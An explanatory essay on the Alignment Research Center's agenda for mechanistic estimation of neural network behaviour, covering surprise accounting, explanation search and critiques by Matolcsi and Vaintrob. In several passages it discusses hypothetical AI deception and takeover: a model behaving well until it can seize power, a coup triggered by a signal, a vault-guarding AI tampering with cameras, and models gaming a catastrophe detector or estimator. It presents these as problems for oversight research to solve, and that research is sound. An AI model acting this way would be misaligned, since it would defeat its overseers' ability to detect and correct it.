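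One special case covers all the others. Let $M$ be a general-purpose computer that runs $\theta$ as a program and stops after a million steps. A single estimator for this $M$ would have to work for every such program, given a suitable explanation. Since a program can simulate any other architecture, this estimator would also solve the problem for neural networks.

If the program itself is the random context, the estimator gets no explanation. Most random programs do nothing interesting, but a few contain elaborate structure. The estimator would eventually have to find that structure by itself to keep matching sampling as its time limit grows. Neyman calls this version "arguably bold".

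### Finding the explanation during training

The principle so far claims only that a good explanation exists. The train-and-explain version adds that an algorithm can find it.

Let $T$ be a training algorithm. It takes a random seed $s$, which determines the initial weights and the random choice of training examples, and produces weights $\theta = T(s)$. An explaining algorithm $E$ takes the same seed and produces an explanation $\pi = E(s)$. Because it has the seed, $E$ can follow everything that happens during training. In full, the conjecture is that for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$ such that, for every training algorithm $T$, there is an explaining algorithm $E$ with

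$$\mathrm{Time}(E) \le O(\mathrm{Time}(T))$$

and such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, $\mathbb{G}_M$ is mechanistic, runs in time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$, and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mu(c,s)\bigr)^2\Bigr] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_{c,s}\bigl[\sigma^2(c,s)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta = T(s)$ and $\pi = E(s)$. The terms $\mu(c,s)$ and $\sigma^2(c,s)$ are the mean and variance of the network's output over $x$, given the context $c$ and the weights that training produces from the seed $s$.

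The average now runs over seeds as well as contexts. The estimator isn't given the seed, so $\pi$ must contain any information about the training that the estimator needs, including facts that it can't verify from the weights.

This version doesn't directly limit the length of $\pi$. Training a large model takes far more operations than the model has weights, so $E$ would have time to write a string much longer than $\theta$. But the estimator wouldn't have time to read a very long string unless the tolerance was very small.

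The version without a search is the special case where $T$ and $E$ both have unlimited time. $T$ can go through every setting of the weights and choose the one that is hardest to explain, and $E$ can find the most helpful explanation of those weights. The claim is then just that every network has a good explanation. ARC expects that for any limit on the time or memory of $T$, there is also an $E$ with a similar limit that can explain the weights $T$ finds.

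*Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, an outline of ARC's thinking, sorts the problems into three settings, which fit the principle as follows:

| Setting | Weights $\theta$ | Explanation $\pi$ | Error averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None (random weights count as part of $c$) | None | Contexts |
| Worst case | Any | The best string of length $O(\lvert\theta\rvert)$ | Contexts |
| Trained | $T(s)$ | $E(s)$ | Contexts and seeds |

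A network with random weights has no learned structure, so it needs no explanation. ARC treats random networks as the base case because an estimator that fails on them is unlikely to work on trained ones.

The conjecture doesn't give a way to construct $E$. Even with a proof that a suitable $E$ exists for every $T$, developers might not know which algorithm to run alongside gradient descent. They would also need a constant factor small enough to keep the alignment tax acceptable.

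### Guarantees on average

Sampling has a stronger guarantee than ARC's principle in one respect. Its expected squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance for each network and context separately. The train-and-explain version guarantees this only on average over all contexts and seeds, so small errors in some cases can offset large ones in others.

If the average variance is 0.25 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the average squared error can be at most 0.000025. An estimator could meet this limit by being exactly right in 39,999 of 40,000 cases and returning 0 in the other, where the true answer is 1. Sampling would never make that mistake, because a network that always outputs 1 also outputs 1 on every sample.

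Some averaging is unavoidable. As ARC points out in *AlgZoo*, an estimate for one network could be close by luck, so a fair test has to cover networks trained from many seeds. But a developer may train only one large model and will want to know how accurate the estimate is for that model. The claim also covers only randomly drawn contexts. If someone searches for contexts where the estimate is wrong, the average is little help in predicting what they will find.

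The order of the conditions leaves another gap when developers train a model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe. If they compute the estimate with an explaining algorithm $E_1$, then $E_1$ becomes part of the training algorithm. The principle implies that some explaining algorithm works for this combined training, but it might be a different one, $E_2$, so the $E_1$ estimates that shaped the model could be inaccurate. ARC would need an explaining algorithm that still works when the training depends on it.

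### What does matching sampling mean for rare events?

The standard is weakest for the events that ARC most wants to prevent. Suppose a catastrophe has probability $p$. The variance of the detector's output is $p(1-p)$, which is almost exactly $p$ when $p$ is small. An estimator that always returns 0 has a squared error of $p^2$, so it matches sampling whenever

$$p^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, p(1-p)$$

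This is true whenever $p$ is a little below $\varepsilon^2$, that is, below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of runs. With a million runs and a catastrophe probability of $10^{-18}$, the standard allows an error of $10^{-12}$, a million times the probability. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) make the same point about sampling in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, where they note that sampling with $N$ runs does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below $1/N$.

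Matching sampling on such an event is therefore easy but useless, and a useful estimator has to beat sampling by a huge margin. Christiano and colleagues give an extreme example in which the probability that a circuit outputs 1 is either $2^{-256}$ or $2^{-512}$. Sampling would need about $2^{256}$ runs to distinguish the two, while for many circuits a heuristic argument can do it exponentially faster. The statement does not require the estimator to find that argument within a practical number of runs.

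ARC hopes it will anyway. An estimator that matches sampling on every network, including those with the least helpful structure, should do far better on trained networks, which have a lot to exploit. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Given the computing time of a few million runs, the standard requires a rough estimate of each condition's probability. An estimator that can also detect that the conditions are independent would only have to multiply these estimates. This makes ARC's hope plausible, but the hope is still an additional assumption.

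We can get a stronger result by applying the principle to better sampling methods. Suppose a procedure samples the three conditions separately, 100 million times each, and multiplies the results. Its estimate of $10^{-18}$ would typically be off by about 17%. If we treat the whole procedure as the architecture $M$ and its random choices as the input $x$, then with $\varepsilon = 1$ the principle requires a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one run of the procedure and is at least as accurate. Returning 0 would no longer be good enough, because it would be off by 100%.

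The same reasoning works for any sampling method that is right on average. It isn't quite a proof, since a single estimator would have to work for methods of every size. Wu and colleagues make the broader conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure if it has access to how training selected the weights. They note that this would let us estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play any games. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano goes further and conjectures that mechanistic estimates of any quantity improve faster than the best empirical ones as computing time grows.

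For rare events, a developer can set a demanding standard only by naming a sampling method that already works. Writing down the procedure above requires knowing that the catastrophe happens only under three independent conditions, and where in the network to find them. Nobody has that knowledge for a large trained network, and ARC wants $\pi$ to provide it.

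## What would the search optimize, and how could it fail?

The matching sampling principle gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) a way to judge a finished explanation, but gradient descent needs a score that it can compute at every step and that improves slightly whenever the explanation does. In 2022, ARC argued that finding an explanation would be a search problem with an easily computed objective if someone first defined what an explanation is. ARC has not yet found such a definition. It thought that reducing the problem to a search would be progress even if the search turned out to be intractable, because people often can't define what they want from alignment.

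### What is still missing

The first gap is the estimator. None of the candidates has all six properties that ARC asked for in 2022, and an estimator could have some of them and still behave strangely. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues looked for a further property that would rule out the strange ones. They started from the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it could then correct them in advance. If $\Pi$ is a set of arguments and $\Pi'$ is a smaller set taken from it, this suggests

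$$\mathbb{G}(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi')$$

In the earlier example, the estimate for the sum of twenty unknown digits starts at 90. Before the estimator is given an argument about the first digit, it should predict that its next estimate will also be 90, because the digit is as likely to be low as high.

An estimator can meet this requirement trivially, by recognizing questions about its own estimates and returning the required answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring that the estimator's real errors average out to zero over some known collection of problems and not correlate with the input estimates. This caused problems in simple cases. In one, finding the right weighted sum of two estimates was #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. In another, the combined estimate could be negative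 for a quantity that obviously couldn't be. By the end of the paper, they had not found a property they were satisfied with.

So both the definition and the words "easily computed" are in doubt. The same paper calls the choice of loss function for learning an explanation an open question, though ARC has some rough ideas about what the loss might measure.

### Counting coincidences

The most developed idea is surprise accounting, which the Alignment Research Center described in 2024. It measures how surprising a fact remains after we have heard the explanation, and adds a charge for the explanation itself:

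$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

Both parts are measured in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so correctly guessing a coin flip carries one bit. Each yes-or-no detail that worked out for no apparent reason adds one bit to the explanation's penalty.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs that feed into two halves. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, and some connections have a NOT that flips the value. A final gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as 256 coin flips all coming up heads.

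| What the explanation points out | Bits spent | Chance of TRUE per input | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOTs in the two halves correspond | 16 | 78.1% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

The second row uses the fact that an OR gate gives TRUE in three cases out of four, which leaves $256 \times \log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106.25$ bits. For the third row, we compare the 15 connections in one half with their counterparts in the other. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This makes the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between them is −1 at the first layer and shrinks by half at each layer after that, so it is −0.125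 at the final gate, which raises the chance of TRUE a little. The resulting saving is barely enough to offset the 15 extra bits.

The last seven bits remove all the remaining surprise. Once we notice that every AND has an OR as its counterpart, we can see that one half is the exact negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true.

To judge whether there could be a better explanation than the 23-bit one, ARC suggests comparing those 23 bits with the amount of selection that went into producing the fact. Whoever built this circuit chose one half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR. This fixed seven gates, 15 connections and the final gate, or 23 binary choices in all. The two numbers match, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

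This scoring also gives no net credit to explanations that merely list the answers, since a list of 256 outputs takes 256 bits to write and saves 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues made a similar point about exhaustive proofs in 2022. Their rough score was the logarithm of the estimated probability minus the length of the argument, although they thought length was too crude because not every step of an argument is a coincidence. If a network has memorized unrelated facts, a lookup table may still be the best explanation available.

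The accounting is less clear for a real network, whose explanation would contain billions of numbers such as 0.37 instead of a few yes-or-no details. ARC notes a resemblance to the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that statisticians use to compare models. That formula adds a penalty of about ten bits per adjustable number when there are a million data points. But it assumes that the data points are drawn independently, and nobody has worked out how large the penalty should be for a number that describes part of a neural network.

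### An explanation as a shorter program

Another idea is that structure always makes a network easier to describe. If a table of weights has a million entries but is the product of two thin tables with 10,000 entries each, we can describe it with just the thin tables and quickly multiply them to rebuild it. The Alignment Research Center sketched a plan based on this idea in 2025. Researchers would first build an estimator that works without an explanation on networks whose weights can't be quickly rebuilt by a much shorter program. For any other network, the explanation $\pi$ would be a much shorter program that quickly rebuilds the weights. The estimator would check that $\pi$ produces the right weights, then analyze $\pi$ instead of the network.

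The hope behind the first step is that a network with no shorter description behaves like one with random weights, which ARC already has some idea how to handle. But needing a longer description doesn't imply having more structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity, and a million random bits have a complexity of about a million. Yet the random bits contain no more structure than the zeros, and we can describe everything important about them in a few words.

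Sophistication measures only the structured part. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of strings in which ours looks like a random member. If we flip a coin 500,000 times and write each result down twice, the string's complexity is about 500,000 bits, but its sophistication is tiny, because "every bit appears twice" describes the set and the rest is chance. Similarly, the structured part of a network's description would specify a family of networks, and the estimator would only have to be accurate for typical members of that family. For the earlier circuit in which only ten of 100 input bits matter, the structured part is the fact that the other 90 have no effect.

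Neither quantity is computable without a time limit, because both definitions let programs run for any length of time. Adding a limit makes them computable, but the choice of limit matters a great deal. For example, the short description of AlphaZero's training reproduces the network only by repeating the whole run. If the program must finish within a few operations per weight, that description no longer qualifies, and we may need a much longer one. The series of programs that ARC suggested as advice would contain one such description for each time limit.

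Program length is easy to measure, which gives compression a clearer objective than surprise accounting. But it is a bad objective for gradient descent, because changing one character of a program usually breaks it, and the score can't be used to work out which change to make next. ARC also says it is unclear whether an algorithm could find the compression while the network is training.

### What gradient descent needs

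One way around this is to fix the form of the explanation in advance and adjust only the numbers in it. In the example with thin tables, gradient descent can change their 20,000 entries to reduce the mismatch with the real weights. In the circuit, each "same" or "different" label could become a number between −1 and 1. This works only if the chosen form can express the structure the network contains.

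In 2024 Christiano and colleagues proposed a more general form, a statistical model of the network's activations at each layer. The loss would have two parts. The first would penalize models of neighboring layers that contradict each other. For example, if one model gives a neuron's input a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's output after negative values are set to zero should average about 0.40, so a model of the next layer that puts the average at 0.7 would be penalized. The second part would measure how well the models account for the behavior in question. Without the first part, the search could ignore the network and choose a model of the last layer that gives the right answer.

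Simple normal distributions can't express most of what a network does. ARC would need a much richer family of models, as well as a loss whose lowest point is a real explanation. The paper calls both challenges difficult but surmountable.

Speed is another constraint. A program computes a gradient through a backward pass, working backward from the loss to find how much each number contributed to it. For an ordinary network, this takes about twice as much computation as running the network forward. ARC limits the length of the explanation partly to keep its backward pass about as fast as the model's. The estimator has to be fast too. If each training step uses 1,000 examples, an estimator limited to the same amount of computation can match the accuracy of only 1,000 samples, a tolerance of about 0.03.

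Ordinary training works with rough estimates of the loss because their errors are random and cancel out over many steps. A mechanistic estimator's errors come from structure that the explanation leaves out, so they could push in the same direction at every step instead of canceling.

### True arguments that mislead

The search might find the wrong arguments even with a good score. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2022 that a heuristic argument can make an estimate worse even though every step in it is correct. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. We then prove that $A = 1$, so we raise the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, which is closer to our original estimate than to the new one.

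That error was bad luck, but someone who selects the arguments can cause a much larger one. Take a sum of 10,000 terms, of which 5,050 are 1 and 4,950 are −1. The true total is 100, so an estimate of 0 is quite good. If an argument includes only the positive terms, the estimate rises to 5,050, because the estimator has no evidence that the remaining terms are negative and counts them as zero. More arguments of the same kind don't help until they cover nearly all the terms.

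A debate in which one side tries to raise the estimate and the other tries to lower it may not fix this, as a counterexample in the 2022 paper shows. Suppose a third of the terms are 2 and the rest are −1, so that they average zero. Each side can work out one term per turn. One debater always presents a 2 and the other always presents a −1, so each round raises the estimate by 1. With 3,000 terms, the estimate after 1,000 rounds is 1,000, although the true sum is 0. The debater who argues for a high number wins because the positive terms are larger in magnitude than the negative ones.

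This problem matters here because a search selects arguments by their effect. For mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC would search for arguments that lower the estimate of the network's loss. With no arguments, the estimator should treat the network as random and predict a high loss. An argument can lower that estimate by showing how the network solves its task, but it could also lower it by working through only the inputs on which the network happens to do well.

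Surprise accounting helps here. In the sum of 10,000 terms, a total of exactly 100 carries only about 8 bits of surprise, while working out the 5,050 positive terms takes about 5,050 bits, so the empty explanation scores far better. Christiano and colleagues (2024) conclude that such penalties would help a search find good arguments but wouldn't stop the estimator from being wrong if someone gave it bad ones. They leave open whether the estimator should detect the selection.

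That division of labor is reasonable if developers control the search and the penalty works. But the estimates are still only as trustworthy as the search that produced the arguments, a weakness that proofs don't have.

### When small steps lead nowhere

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) argument for local search requires that small changes to the model need only small changes to the explanation. ARC didn't describe a training run that breaks this condition, but the earlier network that memorizes addition problems might break it when it starts using a general method. An explanation that contains both the list of answers and the method is longer than either alone, so the search has to accept a worse score before reaching a better one, and gradient descent avoids such steps.

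A developer could maintain several candidate explanations at once and switch when another becomes better than the one in use. Three candidates would take about three times as much computation as one, which ARC's principle allows because the factor is constant. But this helps only if one of the candidates is already close to the new explanation when the change happens. Starting a fresh search at every suspected change would take much more computation.

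The same difficulty can arise when the network isn't changing. A search can reach a local optimum, an explanation that is better than everything close to it but much worse than the best one. ARC's posts don't discuss this failure, but the circuit illustrates it. Suppose the explanation already accounts for the final OR gate, and the search starts to record how the NOTs correspond, one pair at a time, from the inputs toward the output. The first 14 facts don't change the estimate, because the last pair, not yet recorded, could have a NOT on just one side, which would turn disagreement between the halves into agreement. The total rises from 107.25 bits to 121.25 before the last fact brings it down to 107.17. A search that accepts only improvements would stop at the OR gate and never find the 23-bit explanation.

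A different order works much better. If the search examines the last pair of connections first, the total rises by only one bit. If it then identifies one of the two gates feeding them as an AND and the other as an OR, the total drops to about 80 bits. So the search could succeed if it starts in the right place and accepts small increases in the total.

Using continuous numbers instead of yes-or-no labels doesn't remove the problem. Each input affects the estimated correlation through a product of four labels, one per layer. If all four start at 0.1, a small change to one has only a thousandth of the effect it would have if the other three were 1, so the search gets almost no signal until several labels are roughly right.

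People once had the same worry about neural networks, which also contain long products, but gradient descent trains them anyway. With billions of numbers to adjust, there is nearly always some direction that lowers the loss. Unlike ordinary training, an explaining algorithm can also check which weights just changed and search there first. These are good reasons to try, but what works for networks may not work for explanations. Engineers spent decades finding network architectures that train well, and nobody has yet done the equivalent work for explanations.

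### Training against the estimate

Training a model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe could make the estimate wrong instead of making the model safer. ARC says its plan requires an estimator that is robust to an adversary. The following argument about how badly a less robust estimator could fail is an inference, though it uses only ordinary statistics.

Suppose training considers 1,000 versions of a model, each with a true chance of catastrophe of one in a million, and the estimator is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If developers choose the version with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 1,700 times too low, even though the model is as dangerous as the others. This can happen without any intent on the models' part. Gradient descent would make the problem worse because it can move the model toward the estimator's errors, while this example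 only selects among random errors.

ARC's defense is to break the model into pieces that are too simple to cause trouble alone and cannot combine to cause it. Many of its methods write the estimate as a combination of terms that appear uncorrelated given the information available to the estimator. If 1,000 such terms each have an error of about 1, the errors typically add up to about 32, but they add up to about 1,000 if they all have the same sign. Training against the estimate favors weights that give the errors the same sign, so the explaining algorithm would have to detect each new correlation as training created it. ARC already wants the algorithm to do this, but here regularly missing a single kind of structure could be enough to make the estimate useless.

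A model could also exploit the catastrophe detector instead of the estimator. The estimate might be perfectly accurate about how often the detector raises an alarm, while the model learns to cause harm that the detector doesn't recognize. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center proposed to add an anomaly detector $A$ that raises its own alarm when the output looks safe for an unusual reason. Training would then minimize

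$$\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\max\{C(M(x)),\, A(x)\}\bigr]$$

where $C$ is the catastrophe detector and $M(x)$ is the model's output. By 2026, however, the ARC researcher who wrote about the group's current plans said that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was mostly on the back burner.

Developers could keep a second estimator out of training and use it only as a final check, much as they keep test data separate. This should catch errors peculiar to the first estimator, but not errors the two share. Each time developers reject a model and train another, they also select slightly for models that the second estimator wrongly passes.

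### Is independence the right place to start?

All of these objectives assume that we can describe a network well by saying which of its parts are related and treating the rest as independent. Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to interpretability from mathematics, questioned this in a comment on ARC's overview of its research. He thought the work on independence was useful but saw little evidence that a whole approach to understanding networks should be based on it. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple grid-based programs like the Game of Life. Such programs may be interesting and may even help physicists without being the right basis for physics.

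His more specific criticism was that surprise accounting doesn't provide a way to find an interpretation. It usefully measures how much an interpretation explains if we already have the interpretation and a good way to choose independence assumptions. Vaintrob expected that networks, like brains and physical systems, have special regularities, and that researchers would discover suitable concepts for each by studying real examples. He asked, for instance, which independence assumption would describe how an image model handles the random texture of a cat's fur, and ARC had no proposal.

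Jacob Hilton of ARC called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began, and said his answer didn't fully rebut it. He set out four versions of ARC's idea, from broad to narrow. He was comfortable defending the broadest, but thought the narrowest was probably too specific and that ARC had put too much effort into it. He argued for a mathematical approach on the grounds that mechanistic interpretability had so far done little to beat simpler methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that this was too strict a test for a young science, since Darwin deserved credit long before anyone used his theory to breed better crops.

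Hilton's answer fairly defends looking for a mathematical definition, but it does not answer Vaintrob's main point. The circuit has a neat 23-bit explanation because somebody put it there, and whoever wrote the example knew where to look. Vaintrob's objection would be much weaker if ARC could take a network with structure that nobody had planted, turn that structure into advice, and show that the advice corrects the estimate. In 2026 ARC still had no non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understood, and gave this as the reason for the "half-baked thoughts" in that part of its agenda.

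## How would the search know what needs explaining?

A search for explanations needs a score that rewards explaining the right things. The circuit used to illustrate surprise accounting had one fact to explain, but a language model's behavior involves billions of facts, many of which have no explanation inside the model. Matolcsi's 2025 critique centers on this problem. He recalls that his colleagues often set their hardest questions aside until they had dealt with this one, and he came to think that the project would most likely fail on it. Christiano replied in 2026, after ARC had changed its plan considerably.

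### "Barack" and "Obama"

Given the word "Barack", the early language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama". A full explanation would include the 2008 election, the economic conditions before it and earlier causes, but none of that history is in the network. Someone explaining GPT-2 can take it as a fact about the training text that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities. We can learn them only by observation, because the network's computation doesn't imply them.

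Any explanation of a language model has to take some of these facts as given, but it may take too many. Suppose a model behaves nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to. An explanation could record this as one more regularity in the data without explaining why it holds. Such an explanation would fit the tests equally well if the model were behaving only until it could seize power, so it would be no help with alignment.

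In 2025 ARC also expected to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the chess players' rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. The value of a queen follows from the rules of chess, so in principle it can be worked out without observation. Christiano says this part of the plan was scary. If an explanation may assume the value of a queen, it is unclear what would stop it from also assuming that the model tells the truth.

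ARC no longer believes this. It now holds that an explanation must account for everything that happens inside a purely computational system. Suppose a chess network is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent once it has lost its queen (the figure is Christiano's illustration). The estimator should predict this from the rules of chess and the workings of both players, more accurately than we could by playing games for the same computing time. Measuring a win rate with a typical error of one percentage point takes up to 2,500 games, so given the computing time needed to play them, the estimator's typical error should be smaller than one point.

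The opponent has to be explained too. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that gradient descent would learn this explanation if the opponent is a neural network. For a hand-written chess program, people would have to write the explanation themselves, and ARC conjectures that this would not be much harder than designing the program.

The new position splits the question about GPT-2 in two. ARC has to explain why these weights turn "Barack" into a high probability for "Obama", since that is a question about a computation. The reason the prediction is usually right depends on what people write, so ARC has to learn it from data. A model's good behavior on a given set of prompts is a fact about its computation, so an explanation can't just assume it.

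This makes the goal much clearer and failure harder to excuse. Christiano points out that if ARC can't explain a network that plays chess, it can't attribute the failure to an empirical regularity.

### Apples and the Moon

In the older plan, the explaining algorithm would get a budget, set as a percentage of the model's training compute, and a loss function that gave more credit for explaining important things. It would start with whatever was important and easy to explain, with no sharp line between what to explain and what to accept. ARC hoped the algorithm would explain every part of the model's behavior that could hide deception before the budget ran out. Capacity allocation means deciding what to explain with this budget.

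Matolcsi's example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not how the two are connected. We would normally prefer an explanation that derives both facts from gravity, but a loss that rewards this could lead the search to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model hasn't learned. There are countless connections of this kind, so the search could use all its compute on them and never reach the parts that matter for deception. ARC's argument about compute would also fail, because it compares finding the explanation with finding the model, and this search would be for things that training never found.

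One possible fix is to explain only how the model thinks and ignore its beliefs about the world. Matolcsi doubts that we could separate the two. Some beliefs also need explaining. For example, if a model would start a coup on seeing a certain signal, we may need to understand what it has learned about the situations it will meet after release to estimate how likely that signal is. A model's thinking could also contain many puzzles. People can't explain much of their own psychology, and Matolcsi expects the same of AI systems, so a search could get lost there too.

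ARC's usual answer was that the explanation only has to know as much as the model knows. Matolcsi wasn't sure this had a precise meaning. ARC was then studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network knows.

A defender of the plan replied in the comments that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A model learns to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack" but to use something more general about gravity to work out that pears fall. Gradient descent produces this split by lowering the loss, without anyone specifying which facts to memorize. A good loss for explanations might lead to the same split, so that the search treats a fact as basic only where training does. The search would then never treat deceptive behavior as basic, because a deceptive model acts as it does for a reason.

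Matolcsi objected that training uses capacity for whatever improves the model's performance, and an explanation of scheming might not help with that. The search would have to explain scheming reliably while leaving out the many other things that make no difference to performance, and he saw no loss function that would do this. His objection seems right as applied to the 2025 plan.

### One explanation for the whole model

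Christiano replies that ARC no longer needs to choose which of the model's behaviors to explain. Previously, ARC imagined finding a separate argument for each quantity it wanted to estimate. Now it imagines a family of estimators $\mathbb{G}_m(X \mid \pi)$, where $m$ is the computing budget, $X$ is the quantity to estimate, and $\pi$ is a string about as long as the model's weights. The explaining algorithm learns $\pi$ during training to explain the model itself, before anyone has picked $X$, and the same $\pi$ would serve for all typical questions.

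The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants $\pi$ to contain all of the structure that the model learned. The model's behavior also contains endless unimportant detail, which $\pi$ leaves out. The estimator has to find such detail itself, as it did with the chance figure of 49% in ARC's ten-bit circuit, and it would capture finer details the longer it ran.

This would handle the example of the apples and the Moon. If the model has separate mechanisms for each, $\pi$ describes both, and nothing in the weights requires a theory that connects them. A plan to deceive is also learned structure, so it belongs in $\pi$ whether or not it improves the model's performance.

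The reply depends on $\pi$ being close to complete. If a string of that length could hold only 99% of the learned structure, the search would again have to choose what to leave out, and the missing 1% could include the deception. ARC expects the string to be long enough because of its no-coincidence principle, which is a conjecture. The search could also run out of time before $\pi$ was complete, and gradient descent would probably have worked first on whatever improved the score fastest. Christiano grants that the changes make the agenda look a lot more ambitious, but he thinks they move the difficulty to its earlier steps and make the later ones much more plausible.

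The new plan is also relevant to Matolcsi's worry about having to start the explanation in pre-training. ARC planned to explain why the model predicted text well, and developers would later have to turn this into an explanation of something quite different, such as why the model's actions appear to keep a diamond safe. Matolcsi accepted that this could work in theory. A limited amount of post-training can turn a general text predictor into a specialized assistant, so perhaps the explanation could adapt just as easily.

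If $\pi$ describes the model instead of one success, less needs to be converted. The explaining algorithm adds whatever changes during post-training, and the estimator receives the new question as an input. Christiano's answer defines the task better but does not make it smaller, because ARC would still have to explain all the abilities that pre-training produces, including those that nobody has thought to test.

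### A slow judge of catastrophes

While Matolcsi was at ARC, its other idea for guiding the search was to work backward from catastrophe. Developers would build a catastrophe detector to judge the model's proposed actions. If the detector were reliable and as fast as the model, they could simply use it to block bad actions. ARC therefore assumed a weaker detector that is reliable but too slow to run on every action.

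Such a detector might be a weaker model that developers trust. It may judge an action by a stronger, untrusted model correctly if it can think for a very long time about what the stronger model chose quickly. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center suggested building a detector from several copies of GPT-5 that carefully investigate whether the stronger model is doing anything suspicious.

ARC would then treat the two models as one long computation and explain why it so rarely outputs "catastrophic". ARC hoped the search could work back from this output, through the detector and into the stronger model, to find the parts that affect it. The search would include falling apples only if they affected whether an action was catastrophic.

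Matolcsi says that most of ARC's theoretical work in his last six months there assumed such a detector, but nobody had a plan for tracing its verdict back. He thought this left capacity allocation almost as hard as before. He also had doubts about the detector. It is unclear how much more capable a model becomes by thinking for longer, and even if the weaker model is trustworthy, a huge number of its copies debating one another for a very long time might not be.

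Under the 2026 plan, the search can work without the detector's guidance, but developers still need to define the bad outcomes whose probability they want to estimate. A critic in the comments on *Returning to ARC* argues that no account of a model's computation can supply that definition. For example, whether an employee did what a manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager had misunderstood and how the result affected other people. Most of these facts are not in the employee's head, and the critic thinks most would also be missing from an AI system's weights.

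That objection is correct but limited, and Christiano doesn't dispute it. In reply to a related question, he says ARC is starting with exactly defined computational quantities and will later move on to events people can observe. The hardest step is to refer to something that nobody can define precisely or observe directly, such as whether a diamond is really there when all we have is camera footage. He has ideas for this but calls them "far from a complete story".

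### Explanations that appeal to goals

Most people don't know where the food in a supermarket came from or who delivered it, but they would explain why it is there by saying that the store employs competent people to stock the shelves. This explanation is teleological, meaning that it appeals to a goal. Matolcsi expects formal explanations to need the same shortcut, because there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents.

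The shortcut is dangerous when we are worried about the agent itself. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* has a version of the earlier camera example in which the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. If an AI system guards the vault, we could explain the footage by saying that the system is very competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond. But this would explain the footage equally well if the system had tampered with the cameras. The same problem would arise with any people it hired, or any AI system it built, to guard the vault.

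ARC's new position rules out the shortcut for the guard itself. The system pursues its goal through a computation, so the explanation has to include the mechanism. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that the word "trying" would never appear in the estimator's output. If a chess model stopped trying to win, its estimated chance of winning would drop, because the explanation captures how trying leads to wins. To catch a takeover attempt, developers might estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated. That estimate should rise sharply when the attempt begins, unless the model takes over so skillfully that an investigation would find nothing.

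Christiano agrees with Matolcsi that an AI system that builds another may not know whether the new system is aligned. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned system will solve this problem, but it would offer AI researchers the same techniques it offers human researchers.

The supermarket's employees are different because nobody has their brains available as a computation, so ARC would have to learn from data how reliably they do their jobs. For people, then, Matolcsi's question about how far to rely on goals becomes a question about which facts to learn from data.

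### Facts that come from outside the model

AI systems also rely on tools. If a model solves problems by running Python code, it succeeds partly because Python works. If it uses Google, the reasons for its success include what is on the internet. Matolcsi thought ARC's goals of explaining why the model really succeeds and using only information contained in the model were incompatible.

Christiano answers that explaining the real success, which is the aim, requires facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives the right result when someone types in an expression. ARC would represent these facts in the same flexible way that machine learning does, and use a prediction loss to train the representations to predict various intermediate quantities rather than the raw data. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as learning hypotheses about the data separately from analyzing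 the models that act on it.

Christiano concedes that capacity allocation is a problem here too, since ARC has to decide which facts about the data to learn. It would like to learn roughly the same ones as the model. The model learned about the world by lowering its loss, so he argues that if ARC learns everything about the environment needed to predict that loss, it will learn at least everything the model could have learned.

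In practice, both would learn only approximately, and a rare fact has little effect on the loss. A fact that saves ten bits on one word in a billion lowers the average loss by only 0.00000001 bits per word. The model could have learned such a fact while ARC's description of the data lacked it, even if the predicted loss was almost exactly right. This omission might not matter for most questions, but a plan to cause a catastrophe could depend on such a fact. Christiano has not yet explained how to ensure that both learn the same rare facts.

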